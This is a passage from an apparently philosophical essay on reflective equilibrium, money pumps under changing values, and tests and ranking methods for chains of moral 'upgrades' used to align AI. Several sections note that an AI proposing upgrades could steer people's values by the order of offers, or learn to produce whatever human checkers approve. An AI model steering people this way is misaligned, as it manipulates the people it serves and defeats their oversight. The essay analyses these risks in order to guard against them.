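| Name the weak chapters | implied | left open |
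| Criticise even if she hasn't asked | implied | ruled out |
| Read the whole book before commenting | implied | implied |
| Leave out criticism that would only hurt | ruled out | implied |
| Praise what works | left open | implied |

The five judgments don't contradict each other, but neither principle covers them all. At first, the best theory combines one principle with the judgment it leaves open at the far end of the list. Two pairs tie for best, "support comes first" plus "name the weak chapters" and "truth comes first" plus "praise what works". In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the program chose the first pair. The judge then rejected unasked criticism because her theory ruled it out. Next, she removed "name the weak chapters" from the theory to make it simpler. Finally, she stopped accepting it as a judgment because nothing in the theory implied it any more.

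If the tie had gone the other way, she would have ended with truth first. The two endpoints score equally well, but they share only one of her five initial judgments, the one about reading the whole book. Three other sets of initial commitments, with the same seven sentences, all led to the endpoint with truth first. So in this model, the endpoint can depend on how a tie is broken, even though different initial commitments can lead to the same endpoint.

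Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, measured how often each of these happens. He generated 13,000 random patterns of implication among seven sentences and ran the model from two random starts in each, 26,000 starts in all. He counted only endpoints that had the best possible score and whose theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

Of the 13,621 starts that reached at least one such endpoint, 10,440 (77%) led to exactly one. The rest led to several, depending on how the program broke ties. Nearly half of all starts never reached an endpoint of this standard, so only 40% of all starts led to exactly one. In 2,444 of the pairs, both starts led to exactly one endpoint, and in 648 of these pairs (27%) those endpoints were the same.

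People can also move closer without reaching the same endpoint. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7% to 31%. Some of this increase came from people resolving their own contradictions, because a set that contradicts itself isn't compatible with anything. But 17% of the pairs that were compatible before reflection were incompatible after it.

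The results changed with the weights in the score:

| Weight on account | Weight on systematicity | Weight on faithfulness | Starts with exactly one endpoint | Pairs that reached the same endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 83% | 34% |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 78% | 31% |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 79% | 24% |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 78% | 15% |

Freivogel supposes that systematicity drives agreement, because it leaves people with fewer theories to choose from. His compatibility figures fit this well, but the share of pairs that reached the same endpoint seems to follow faithfulness more closely, and it was lowest when people were most attached to their initial judgments. Either way, the agreement comes partly from weights that the modeller chose, since people who all like simple theories will agree more often whether or not the truth about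 values is simple.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tried four versions of the model with a much wider range of weights. According to their chapter *General Ensemble Properties*, 58% of setups had more than one best-scoring combination, including any that the simulated person would never reach. Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about how well the versions perform because the results depended so heavily on the setup.

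In all of these simulations, a person has every sentence in front of her from the beginning, so none of them tests the effect of the order in which she meets new cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a model that tests this, in which ten simulated people classify cases one at a time. They use a rule that consists of a typical case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, a person can change the typical case, change the limit, ignore the intuition or put the case off.

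When the ten people had little in common at the start, they reached nearly ten different endpoints. Even people with the same rule and the same intuitions could diverge, and they diverged more if they saw the cases in different orders. More intuitions also led to more divergence, since each conflict forced another choice.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that their simplifications of the model favour the method, so real people should find it even harder to agree. One of the simplifications probably works against it. Nobody in the model may reverse an earlier verdict. This guarantees that each person eventually finishes, but it also means that the first few cases constrain her permanently, so order matters more than it would for someone who can change her mind.

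None of these percentages can serve as an estimate for human beings, because the sentences are random and very few, and the simulated people never talk to each other. But the simulations do show that careful reflection can have more than one endpoint even when nobody makes a mistake. The judge who ends with truth first and the judge who ends with support first had the same start, followed the same rules and reached the best possible score.

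### Error or pluralism

People who disagree after long reflection often assume that someone has made a mistake. Freivogel recommends a mild version of this response, in which people who reach drastically different endpoints suspect that some of them aren't really in equilibrium and reconsider their views in light of the others'.

This is good advice for the judge at Comfort. If she learns that she would have ended at Tact had she heard about it first, she has a reason to look again at what she has stopped noticing. But looking for an error won't help the two judges in the simulation. They differ only because of a tie, so neither could point to a step that the other got wrong.

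People can agree and still be wrong. Carlsmith describes machines that produce such intense bliss that people who use them regularly come to see that experience as the highest good. If everyone's reflection included a session in such a machine, everyone might converge. Someone who hadn't tried it could still reasonably wonder whether the others had discovered something or become addicted.

Freivogel's main conclusion is that reflection can justify several endpoints without justifying just anything. In a second set of simulations, he took 30 patterns of implication and tried all 2,186 possible starting points in each. A median of 870 starting points per pattern led to an endpoint that met the required standard, but the median number of different endpoints they reached was only 22.

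Accepting several endpoints seems right for the strict parent, who ranks neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment above the other. It seems wrong for the judge, because once she lives by Tact, she ranks Comfort below even Candour. Each endpoint may be justified for the person who reaches it, but that doesn't mean she considers the two equally good. We could tell these cases apart by asking people at each endpoint how they would feel about having reached the other. The parent probably wouldn't mind, but the judge at Tact would be dismayed.

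### Acting on what the endpoints share

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He wanted the AI to act only where these extrapolated wishes converge, and to leave the matter alone where they diverge. If they diverged everywhere, he would suspect that somebody had defined the extrapolation badly and should think again.

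The condition is attractive because it doesn't require a complete set of shared values. If nearly all of a person's possible selves would reject a life of eating bricks, she can rule it out without knowing which of them is right.

How much guidance the endpoints share depends on whether we compare endpoints from all starts or from a single start. In the simulations that tried every possible start, each sentence was accepted at some endpoint and rejected at another in all 30 patterns, so the endpoints as a whole had nothing in common. But those starts included every combination of sentences without a flat contradiction, which makes them far more varied than any human population. When Freivogel looked at one start at a time, the endpoints disagreed about every sentence in only 8 of 30,879 cases. Less extreme disagreement could still leave a person with little to go on, as when the only shared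 judgment is the one about reading the book.

Acting only on the concerns that the possible endpoints share can also favor the narrower value, even though the rule seems neutral. Suppose the judge's two possible endpoints are Tact and Comfort. The only concern they share is her friend's feelings, so under this rule she will ignore the truth and act on Comfort.

She could avoid this by comparing the actions each value supports instead of the concerns behind them. Under both values, she shouldn't mock the book, and perhaps she should thank her friend for sharing it. But they differ on whether she should mention that it's bad, which is what the friend wants to know. She can't stay neutral by saying nothing, since the friend will probably take silence as an answer.

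### Judging the paths from here

Carlsmith prefers to give up the search for a self with final authority. His possible selves become advisors, and he has to decide now how far to trust each of them. An altruist can therefore refuse to read the egoist's novel, even though she knows she would be glad to have read it. The judge can choose to hear about Tact first because she currently thinks it's the wisest of the three values.

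A judge who already cares deeply about telling the truth could lose that concern by deferring to reflection, because one of the paths would take it away. A judge with no firm views about the question could reasonably think she has nothing to lose, since she will learn something if all the paths converge, and no endpoint is better than another if they don't.

The weakness of this response, as with the would-be poet, is that a person's present standards may need to improve. A parent who knows only discipline might do better to judge the ways her values could change, without deciding in advance what they should become. Even now, she can probably agree that spending time with her child is a good way to learn and that a month of sleepless nights isn't. She may be unsure about many influences in between, and her views about them could also be mistaken, but she has to start from some judgment of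 her own.

Trust can also come in degrees. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and see the effects of everything he does, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost a good deal, but is much less sure about a version with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world he couldn't understand. Similarly, a judge could give considerable weight to the person she would be after two upgrades and much less to the person she would be after fifty, unless someone could explain the later steps in terms she can follow now.

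In Taylor's account of practical reasoning, we compare a position only with the one before it, so reflection doesn't need an endpoint. The move from Candour to Tact can be a real improvement even if another path from Candour leads to Comfort. But developers who train an AI system on the winning value need a reason to trust the end of one chain over the ends of others, and Taylor's argument only gives them a reason to prefer that value to the one just before it.

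## Money pumps and steering when values themselves change

A judge who goes from Candour to Tact to Comfort and back to Candour ends up with the value she started with, but she can lose other things along the way. Suppose she has 100 units of something she would rather keep, such as money or free evenings, and each new value seems to her worth giving up one unit. After three moves she is back at Candour with 97 units, and she would make the same trades again just as readily.

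Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable to the agent but together leave her worse off by her own standards. They use it to argue that circular preferences are irrational. Value upgrades are a harder case than the usual examples because the agent's values may have changed between paying for the first step and paying for the third.

### The professor and the department head

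Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, gave an early example of a money pump. A department head offers Mr. S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. When two jobs are one rank apart, Mr. S. prefers the higher rank, because the difference in salary is small. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because $1,000 matters more to him than the title. The department head takes $25 to raise him from assistant to associate, and another $25 to make him a full professor. The department head then offers to make him an assistant professor again, since Mr. S. prefers that to being a full professor.

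Davidson and colleagues also made the simpler objection that a rational choice must select an option to which the chooser prefers nothing else, and Mr. S. has no such option. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, isn't sure they meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept for free. They may only have meant that he would regret any choice he made.

The obvious reply is that Mr. S. could stop the pump by foreseeing where the trades lead. Suppose our judge knows that she will get three offers and that the first refusal ends the series. She can reason backwards from the last offer. If she had reached Comfort, she would pay to return to Candour. Accepting Comfort would therefore leave her at Candour with 97 units, and she would rather stop at Tact with 99. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second and ends at Tact, which she considers wiser than Candour.

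Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* gets round this defence with a persistent exploiter. There are still three rounds, but whenever the judge refuses an offer, she gets the same offer again in the next round. She knows that she will accept whatever comes in the last round. Accepting in the second round will therefore take her one step further round the circle than refusing, and she always thinks that the next value is worth a unit. The same reasoning applies in the first round, so she accepts all three offers and finishes at Candour with 97 units. If she had refused all three, she would have had 100. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, makes the same point with a customer called Jones, who has a pint of vanilla ice cream. Refusing the first trade doesn't ensure that Jones keeps the vanilla, because she might accept a later one.

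This version has a weakness of its own. It assumes that the judge would go on trusting herself to choose rationally even after she had made an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem with a different set of offers. Applied to our judge, who starts with Candour and 100 units, they would be:

1. Pay one unit to keep Candour and hear no more offers.
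2. If she refuses, swap Candour for Comfort at no charge.
3. If she refuses again, swap Candour for Tact at no charge.

She would accept the third offer, because she considers Tact wiser than Candour. The second offer is therefore a choice between Comfort and Tact, and she would take Comfort. That makes the first offer a choice between Comfort and Candour with 99 units. She prefers Candour, so she pays a unit for a value she already had. Accepting ends the series, so she never has to rely on herself to choose well after a mistake.

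### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson extends these offers to cycles of any length and lists the six premises the argument needs. The table gives each premise in plain words, along with what it would mean for someone who judges values.

| Premise | In plain words | For a judge of values |
|---|---|---|
| Unexploitability | A rational agent doesn't knowingly pay for what she could have kept for free. | She counts the lost units as a loss. |
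| Continuity of preference | If she prefers one thing to another, she would still prefer it at some small cost. | She would give something up for a wiser value. |
| Backward induction | She predicts her later choices and takes them into account, at least where she has made no irrational choice so far. | She knows which upgrades she would accept later. |
| Separability | Whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. | Values that are no longer on offer don't matter. |
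| Possibility | Someone could face this series of offers. | She can adopt or refuse each value when she gets the offer. |
| Invulnerability | Preferences that force an irrational choice in any possible situation are irrational in every situation. | A cycle counts against her even if nobody ever exploits it. |

The second premise rules out avoiding the money pump by never being willing to pay for anything. It is plausible for preferences, but a wiser-than judgment isn't obviously a preference. Someone can think that a monk in a story became wiser without giving up an evening to become more like him. The participants in the American trial only said whether a fictional person had gained wisdom, and didn't have to give up anything for the values they approved. Unless they also meant to act on their answers, a cycle in those answers would be inconsistent only in the way that a cycle in comparisons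 of height would be.

The premise about possibility is also more demanding here. Mr. S. can sign a new contract in a minute, but a judge can't adopt Comfort that quickly, and adopting it may make her a different kind of judge. Gustafsson accepts that his premise is substantial, because some options can't occur in the order that a pump requires.

### A judge whose values move

Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences fixed throughout his examples. He sees nothing irrational in revising preferences, but he argues that if you have to give up circular ones to avoid exploitation, the argument against them has succeeded. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if he had changed his mind about the first and last jobs after two choices. Neither argument covers a judge whose ranking changes each time she adopts a new value, like this one:

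| Value she lives by | Her ranking, wisest first |
|---|---|
| Candour | Tact, Candour, Comfort |
| Tact | Comfort, Tact, Candour |
| Comfort | Candour, Comfort, Tact |

She is consistent at every moment, but if she considers one offer at a time, she'll pay to go from Candour to Tact, then to Comfort, then back to Candour, and she'll finish with 97 units. The table's rankings are those of Sam, Priya and Lena, whose majority votes formed a cycle, but here one person holds them at different times.

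When a judge's preferences are fixed, the three units are a loss by the standards she has throughout, but when her standards change, we need to say which ones we are using. After a full cycle, she holds Candour again and has the same ranking as when she started, so she prefers 100 units to 97 at both points. Her selves in between would agree if they also care about the units, because the two outcomes they would be comparing both include Candour and differ only in the number of units.

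The agreement disappears if she stops partway round, say at Comfort with 98 units. By the ranking she held at Tact, when she paid for this last move, Comfort is the wisest of the three values. By her original ranking it is the worst, and she paid two units to get there. By her present ranking she would have done better to stay at Candour. A full cycle is unusual because we can judge it without favouring one of her selves over another.

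She might object that she hasn't come back to the same place, because she now knows what it is like to live by Tact and by Comfort, and this knowledge was worth three units. Davidson and colleagues allow for this reply when they suggest treating an option whose value has changed over time as two different options. But if every difference counted, we could excuse any cycle. Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference between them. Having learned something about kindness would pass this test, but holding Candour on a different day of the week would not. The objection also gets weaker each time she repeats the cycle, because she has less left to learn.

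Even when all her selves agree that she lost three units, we can't say which of them made the mistake. Rabinowicz describes a married couple in this position. Suppose they share their savings and have to give the friend with the bad novel a joint answer. The wife prefers Tact to Candour and Candour to Comfort. The husband prefers Comfort to Tact. If they start with Candour, someone can sell Tact to the wife, then Comfort to the husband, then Candour back to the wife, and charge their joint account each time. Neither has circular preferences, but they can be exploited because they disagree and either can spend the money alone.

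In reply to a similar comparison, Gustafsson argues that the earlier and later selves in his pumps all want the same things and know what the others have done, so they should have no trouble coordinating. This is a fair criticism of the judge with a standing cycle, whose preferences stay fixed. But it doesn't apply to the judge in the table, whose selves want different things, much as the husband and wife do.

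### Gandhi's pills and the young Russian

Often a chain of value changes never returns to its starting point, and then no later self has to regret anything. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that will make him a murderer. Gandhi refuses. He accepts the next offer, $1 million for a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1%, because he could give the money to charity and would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone. He might decide to take five such pills and stop at 95% of his original pacifism.

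But once he has taken five, the man deciding about the sixth is slightly less of a pacifist, and 90% doesn't seem so bad to him. If each Gandhi is comfortable with a version of himself that is 5% more murderous, he'll carry on until he is killing people in the streets.

In one respect this is the reverse of a money pump, since Gandhi gets richer with every pill. If each pill removes a hundredth of his original reluctance to murder, he'll have $100 million by the time it is gone. The first Gandhi would consider this a catastrophe, but the last Gandhi has the money and no objection to murder. So, unlike the judge who returns to Candour, he can't settle the matter by looking back. We judge that the first Gandhi was right because we know that murder is wrong, not because of anything in the structure of his choices.

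Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), quoted at length in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), describes someone who foresees such a change. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as "his corrupted later self", and in time his ideals do fade.

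The wife made a promise to her young husband, and the older man he becomes, who has the same name and the same claim on her loyalty, may want her to break it. Parfit (1973) had argued that personal identity matters less when the psychological connections between someone's earlier and later selves are weak, and that past commitments then bind the later self less. This only partly helps the young man. If the older man is practically someone else, the wife has a reason not to let him release her from the promise, but he also has a reason to ask why a stranger's plans should control his land.

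Binding a later self protects whichever values happened to come first. We naturally side with the young man because he is generous, but the story could instead be about a young aristocrat who, afraid of becoming soft-hearted, signs a document that forbids him ever to give land to the peasants. His wife makes the same promise, and he grows kinder with age. A parent who lives by discipline could similarly bind herself to make sure that she never learns anything from curiosity.

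### Foresight, resolve and refusal

Foresight protects the judge with changing values better than it protects the judge with a standing cycle, as long as she knows how her rankings will change. Suppose the persistent exploiter makes her three offers and repeats any that she refuses. If she were at Tact with two rounds left, she would wait a round, because accepting both offers would take her back to Candour, while waiting would leave her at Comfort, which she would then rank first. At Candour, she therefore foresees that she will end at Comfort, which she now ranks last, if she accepts in either of the first two rounds. She refuses twice, accepts Tact in the final round and ends with her present favourite and 99 units. In the same situation, the judge with the standing cycle loses three units and gets nothing for them.

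The version that begins by charging her to keep Candour doesn't work on her either. She lives by Candour while she considers all the offers, so she applies one consistent ranking to them. She refuses to pay, refuses Comfort and takes Tact for free.

But someone who foresees a change in his values can still end up paying for what he could have kept for free. Suppose the young Russian has arranged the gift of land at no cost, and a lawyer offers to make it irrevocable for 500 roubles. He pays, because otherwise his older self will cancel the gift. If he had refused and his older self had left the gift alone, the peasants would have had the land and he would have kept the 500 roubles. This has the same form as paying a unit to keep Candour, yet it seems sensible, since he is insuring himself against someone with other aims. So the premise that it is irrational to pay for what you could have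 kept for free is convincing only if the self who could have kept it shares your preferences.

Most people can't predict their values this well. The judge in the example knows how Comfort will make her feel about Tact before she has tried either, and few of us know this about values we have never lived by. Gustafsson requires the agent to know all the offers in advance, because an agent who loses to someone better informed need not be irrational. A person who hears one transition story at a time, without knowing what comes next, doesn't meet this condition. If the chain leads her in a circle, that is some evidence of a flaw in the chain, but very little evidence that she is irrational.

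Another defence is to make a plan and stick to it, which the philosopher Ned McClennen called resolute choice. As Rabinowicz describes it, a resolute agent considers every outcome she could reach, picks one worth choosing and follows the path to it. On his account, her commitment changes how she evaluates offers along the way. A judge with a standing cycle could plan to stop at Tact, and when offered Comfort she would no longer think it better.

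A resolute judge can only plan for an outcome if at least one is worth choosing. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still choose sensibly when all the options are in front of her, and vicious if she can't. A judge with a vicious cycle therefore has no outcome worth choosing to plan for.

Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to his argument. If the judge sticks to her plan when she would now rather abandon it, she acts against her own preferences. If the plan changes her preferences, she escapes by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what Gustafsson argued she should do. If the plan makes her unable to accept later offers, she had an extra option at the start, and the exploiter can charge for it. If she likes keeping to plans, Gustafsson asks why an earlier decision should matter to her once the reasons for it have gone.

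His last question is harder to answer for a standing cycle than for changing values, because a judge with a cycle has the same reasons throughout and the plan adds nothing to them. A Gandhi who has taken five pills has a better answer, since he knows that the first five caused his feelings about the sixth. He may keep to his limit because he trusts the judgment he had before taking any pills. But he might not, because the pills weaken the concern that would make him want to.

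Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resolve than Gustafsson is, but doesn't think rationality requires it. He regards it as a form of self-control, which varies between people and tends to weaken over longer periods. He suggests that a wise agent should consider only plans she expects to carry out. That may rule out most plans to keep the same values for thirty years.

The third defence is to refuse the first step, which always works but can mean giving up something valuable. Gandhi would give up a million dollars for charity to avoid a change that nobody might ever notice. The judge at Candour would give up Tact, which could be a real improvement, because it might lead to Comfort. Alexander prefers a fence partway down the slope. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The fence's exact position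 is arbitrary, and Gandhi at 95% will want to move it to 90%, so he needs the friend to hold him to it.

The judge could also count the preferences of all her selves in advance. Suppose a value gets two points for each of her three rankings that puts it first and one point for each that puts it second. Candour, Tact and Comfort then get three points each, so she has no reason to pay for a move to any of them and should keep her 100 units. This method helps Gandhi much less. A murderous Gandhi exists only if Gandhi takes the pills, so he would have to decide whether that man gets a vote before deciding whether to create him.

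### Steering without charging

If a judge's accepted upgrades contain no cycle, nobody can money-pump her, because no series of accepted upgrades leads back to the value she started with. Someone could still charge her for each upgrade, but each payment would get her a value she considers wiser, and the charges would stop at the endpoint.

Swaps between values on a par are a little less safe. Suppose a parent with 100 units considers curiosity and a healthy family environment on a par, and losing one unit wouldn't change this. She might swap curiosity for a healthy family environment, then give up one unit to swap back, leaving her with curiosity and 99 units. Gustafsson points out that nothing forces her to make the second swap, so an exploiter can't rely on it. A moral graph wouldn't prompt either swap, since it has no arrow between such values.

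An acyclic graph still allows steering. If upgrades from the same starting point can lead to different endpoints, whoever chooses which upgrades to offer can choose the endpoint without charging anything.

Suppose a judge scores each value from 0 to 100 for how much attention it pays to the truth and to her friend's feelings. She accepts a move if the total goes up and neither score falls by more than 10. Since every move she accepts raises the total, her upgrades can't form a cycle. She starts at Candour, and there are two routes:

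| Route | Value | Truth | Feelings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Candour | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First route | Gentle Candour | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| | Tact | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Second route | Diplomacy | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| | Encouragement | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| | Reassurance | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| | Comfort | 20 | 90 | 110 |

If someone offers her the values on the first route, she ends at Tact. If someone offers her those on the second, she gives up 10 points of truth at each step, gains 20 points of feeling, and ends at Comfort. She wouldn't move from either endpoint to the other. She would have refused Comfort if someone had offered it at the start, because it scores 40 points lower on truth than Candour does.

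Someone can steer her just by not mentioning Tact until she reaches Reassurance, without lying or hiding what any value involves. At Diplomacy or Encouragement, she would still accept Tact if she heard about it. At Reassurance she wouldn't, because she would now lose 20 points of attention to her friend's feelings by switching. This third step removes the way back, although it looks no different from the first two.

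In the American trial, GPT-4 had some of this power because it decided which pairs of values got a story, though participants voted on moves and didn't have to make them. An AI system that proposed upgrades to people one at a time would have more of it, even if those people checked every proposal honestly.

The judge could protect herself by comparing each offer with Candour as well as with the value she has now. She would then refuse Encouragement, which is 20 points below Candour on truth. This is Gandhi's fence again, and it has the same drawback, because she would also refuse a value that deserved to replace Candour if it was 20 points lower on truth.

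### Irrational or only vulnerable

Rabinowicz accepts that foresight won't always protect people with circular preferences from money pumps, but denies that this proves them irrational. He thinks we should ask whether someone's preferences have good grounds as well as whether they serve her well. One of his examples has three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. The shades are so close that when the owner compares any two boxes, she can see a difference in only one colour. She prefers the second box to the first for its blue ball, the third to the second for its green ball, and the first to the third for its red ball. Her preferences form a cycle, and she has a good reason for each.

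He also compares cycles with changes of belief. Suppose someone may soon be brainwashed into doubting a claim she now has good reason to believe. She thinks there is a one in five chance that her confidence in it will drop to a half. She also thinks the claim will still be three quarters likely if that happens. A bookmaker sells her two bets. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if her confidence drops. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if the claim is true, with a refund if her confidence doesn't drop. Both are fair by her present estimates. If her confidence does drop, the bookmaker buys the second bet back for 10, which will then seem fair to her.

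She loses 1 whatever happens. If her confidence holds, she loses 1 on the first bet. If it drops, she gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second. She can be exploited because she rightly distrusts her future self, yet it would be foolish to avoid the loss by adopting now the doubts she expects brainwashing to cause.

Rabinowicz admits that one could resist the comparison, because someone with circular preferences doesn't expect to get worse. This objection seems right and suggests a different verdict on each judge. The woman in the betting example closely resembles the young Russian and the judge whose rankings change. All three can lose something because their earlier and later selves disagree, and none of them need be irrational at any moment. Rabinowicz thinks that staying unified over time is desirable but that rationality doesn't require it.

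The judge with a standing cycle has no such excuse. If she knows all the offers, counts the units as a loss and means to act on her judgments, she gives up units to keep a value she could have kept by doing nothing, and only her own preferences stop her from doing nothing. Gustafsson's argument is a strong reason to think that she must give up at least one of her three judgments, though it doesn't identify which. The ornaments example shows that each judgment can have a good reason behind it, but those separate reasons don't by themselves justify holding all three together.

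In a majority cycle, Priya, Sam and Lena each have a consistent ranking, so the money pump argument doesn't count against any of them. But a developer who retrained an AI system every time their majority approved an upgrade would pay for three rounds of training and end up with the first system again. The developer would have a standing cycle even though none of the raters has one, and a change in values wouldn't explain it.

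The money-pump argument mostly doesn't apply to steering. Gustafsson would object to the judge with the scores, because she accepts the steps from Candour to Diplomacy and from Diplomacy to Encouragement but not the direct move. His separate money-pump argument that preferences must be transitive also assumes that she can rank any two options or is indifferent between them. A complete, transitive ranking at every moment would protect her from paying for the same value twice, but if that ranking still changed with the value she adopted, someone else could choose which value she ends up with. For example, someone who offered Comfort before Tact could leave her at Comfort, as happened to the judge who had just made a friend cry.

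## Testing a chain and dealing with the cycles found

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could keep adding values and arrows to the moral graph, and that people would check each one. If an upgrade were too hard for people to judge, a weaker AI system could check it, and people would check that system. They call this "a kind of process-based moral supervision".

A system that proposes enough upgrades will get some bad ones approved. Suppose the checkers wrongly approve one bad upgrade in 20. Someone who writes three bad transition stories will probably get none through, but a system that writes a thousand will get about 50 through, which is enough for a long chain. Even if the system doesn't intend this, it will tend to produce whatever the checkers find persuasive if its training rewards approved upgrades.

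Even if the checkers judge every step correctly by their own standards, they haven't approved the whole chain. The judge who scored values for truth and feelings accepted all four steps from Candour to Comfort but would have refused the direct move. To discover this, someone has to ask her to compare the first value with the last.

If she refuses the direct move, the researcher can search for the step where her answer changes. In a chain of 32 upgrades whose first step she accepts, the researcher asks her to compare the starting value with one near the middle, then keeps halving the part of the chain where her answer changes. After at most five questions, they have found two neighbouring values such that she accepts a direct move from the start to the earlier one but not to the later one. She also accepted the step between them, so her judgements about the three values are intransitive. On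 the route from Candour to Comfort, the search finds the step from Diplomacy to Encouragement.

If people refuse to move directly from the start of a chain to its end, that doesn't prove the chain is bad, since some improvements make sense only to people who have taken the earlier steps. A useful check is to ask both people who have been through the chain and people who have seen only its two ends whether they approve of the overall change. If only the first group approves, the chain has changed their standards, and somebody has to work out whether they learned something or were steered.

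### Five tests

A fuller check of a chain would combine five tests:

| Test | What the judge does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Close each triangle | After accepting A to B and B to C, she compares A with C. | A cycle, or support that travels along the chain without her agreement |
| Rejoin each fork | She considers further moves from both branches. | Several endpoints, even with fixed verdicts |
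| Randomise the steps | Judges with the same start get different intermediate values. | Endpoints that depend on who chooses the offers |
| Compare the ends | She compares the first value with the last. | Losses too small to notice at any one step |
| Repeat after a delay | She answers the same questions some weeks later. | Answers that depend on chance or mood |

If every pair of values has a winner, checking every set of three is enough to detect any cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, under this condition, any cycle implies a cycle of three. Suppose the judged upgrades run from A to B to C to D and back to A. If C is judged wiser than A, then A, C and D form a cycle. If A is judged wiser than C, then A, B and C do. The same argument shortens any longer cycle until only three values are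 left.

Checking only the triangles can miss a cycle if some pairs have no verdict. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which every triangle is consistent but six of the options form a loop. This could easily happen in a graph as sparse as the American trial's.

When every pair has a winner, researchers can count the loops of three without listing the triangles. For $n$ values, let $d_i$ be the number of comparisons that value $i$ wins minus the number it loses. Jiang and colleagues give a formula from the statisticians Kendall and Smith for the number of loops:

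$$N=\frac{n(n^2-1)}{24}-\frac{1}{8}\sum_i d_i^2.$$

Five values in a perfect ranking have differences of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, so $N=0$. If each value wins two comparisons and loses two, $N=5$, the maximum for five values.

The repeated questions show how many of these loops to expect from mistakes alone. If a judge has a consistent ranking and makes mistakes independently and at the same rate on every pair, the share of triangles that loop should be half the share of answers that change between sessions. A judge who changes 18% of her answers should have loops in about 9% of her triangles. A much higher figure would suggest that mistakes aren't the only cause. If she remembers her first answers, though, she will seem more reliable than she is.

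The five parenting values that Maya and Tom judged make a convenient small graph, with 10 pairs and 10 triangles. A judge who sees each pair with the cards in both orders, then repeats this after a delay, answers 40 questions, which cover every test except randomising the steps. Fifty judges would give 2,000 answers and a roughly 80% chance of distinguishing a 70–30 split from an even one at the 5% significance level.

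Randomising the steps requires new judges, because the first fifty have already seen all the values. Suppose 120 people start at discipline, with half hearing about curiosity first and half about a healthy family environment. Each person considers the other four values in turn, then compares her final value with discipline and with the other group's most common endpoint. This adds 720 judgments and gives a similar chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 75% in the share of people who reach a given endpoint. The total is 2,720 judgments for five values, almost twice as many votes as the American trial could have collected for 85 values.

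Testing all 85 values this thoroughly would be impractical, since one judge would have to answer 14,280 questions. Checking only the places where the graph already has two arrows in a row would take fewer judgments. If the trial's 100 arrows fell at random, there would be about 115 such places, and asking 50 judges about each place once would take 5,750 judgments. The judges should compare the cards without a story, because a story that runs one way could make any triangle seem to close.

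### What PageRank does with a cycle

Suppose the tests find a cycle that won't go away. The developer still needs to rank the values, and PageRank will produce a ranking whether or not there is a cycle. It gives each value $v$ the score

$$R(v)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{u\to v}\frac{R(u)}{L(u)},$$

where $N$ is the number of values, the sum covers every value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $L(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$. The damping factor $d$, usually 0.85, sets how much of a value's score travels along its arrows. The rest of the total score goes to all the values in equal shares.

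With arrows from Candour to Tact, Tact to Comfort and Comfort to Candour, each value scores one third. Now add a fourth value, Bluntness, which attends only to speaking one's mind, and an arrow from Bluntness to Candour. The scores become:

| Value | Score |
|---|---|
| Candour | 0.333 |
| Tact | 0.320 |
| Comfort | 0.310 |
| Bluntness | 0.038 |

Candour wins only because someone compared it with Bluntness, a value that nobody recommends. The judges considered Tact wiser than Candour, and Tact would win if the extra arrow went from Bluntness to Tact instead. So when the top values form a cycle, whoever proposes the comparisons can choose the winner by adding a poor value beneath the one they favour, even if every judge votes honestly.

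Ignoring the cycle's arrows, as Klingefjord and colleagues did with theirs, would leave only the arrow from Bluntness to Candour. Candour would then win by more, with 0.381 to 0.206 for each of the others, if values without outgoing arrows spread their support evenly. PageRank passes support round a cycle until the scores settle, and the cycle can't be detected from the scores alone.

### Separating the ranking from the loop

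The method of Jiang and colleagues, known as HodgeRank after the branch of mathematics it comes from, does reveal the loop. It uses margins, which measure how strongly judges favour one option over another. If $Y_{ij}$ is the margin by which $j$ beats $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the number of people who compared them, the method finds the scores $s$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(s_j-s_i-Y_{ij})^2.$$

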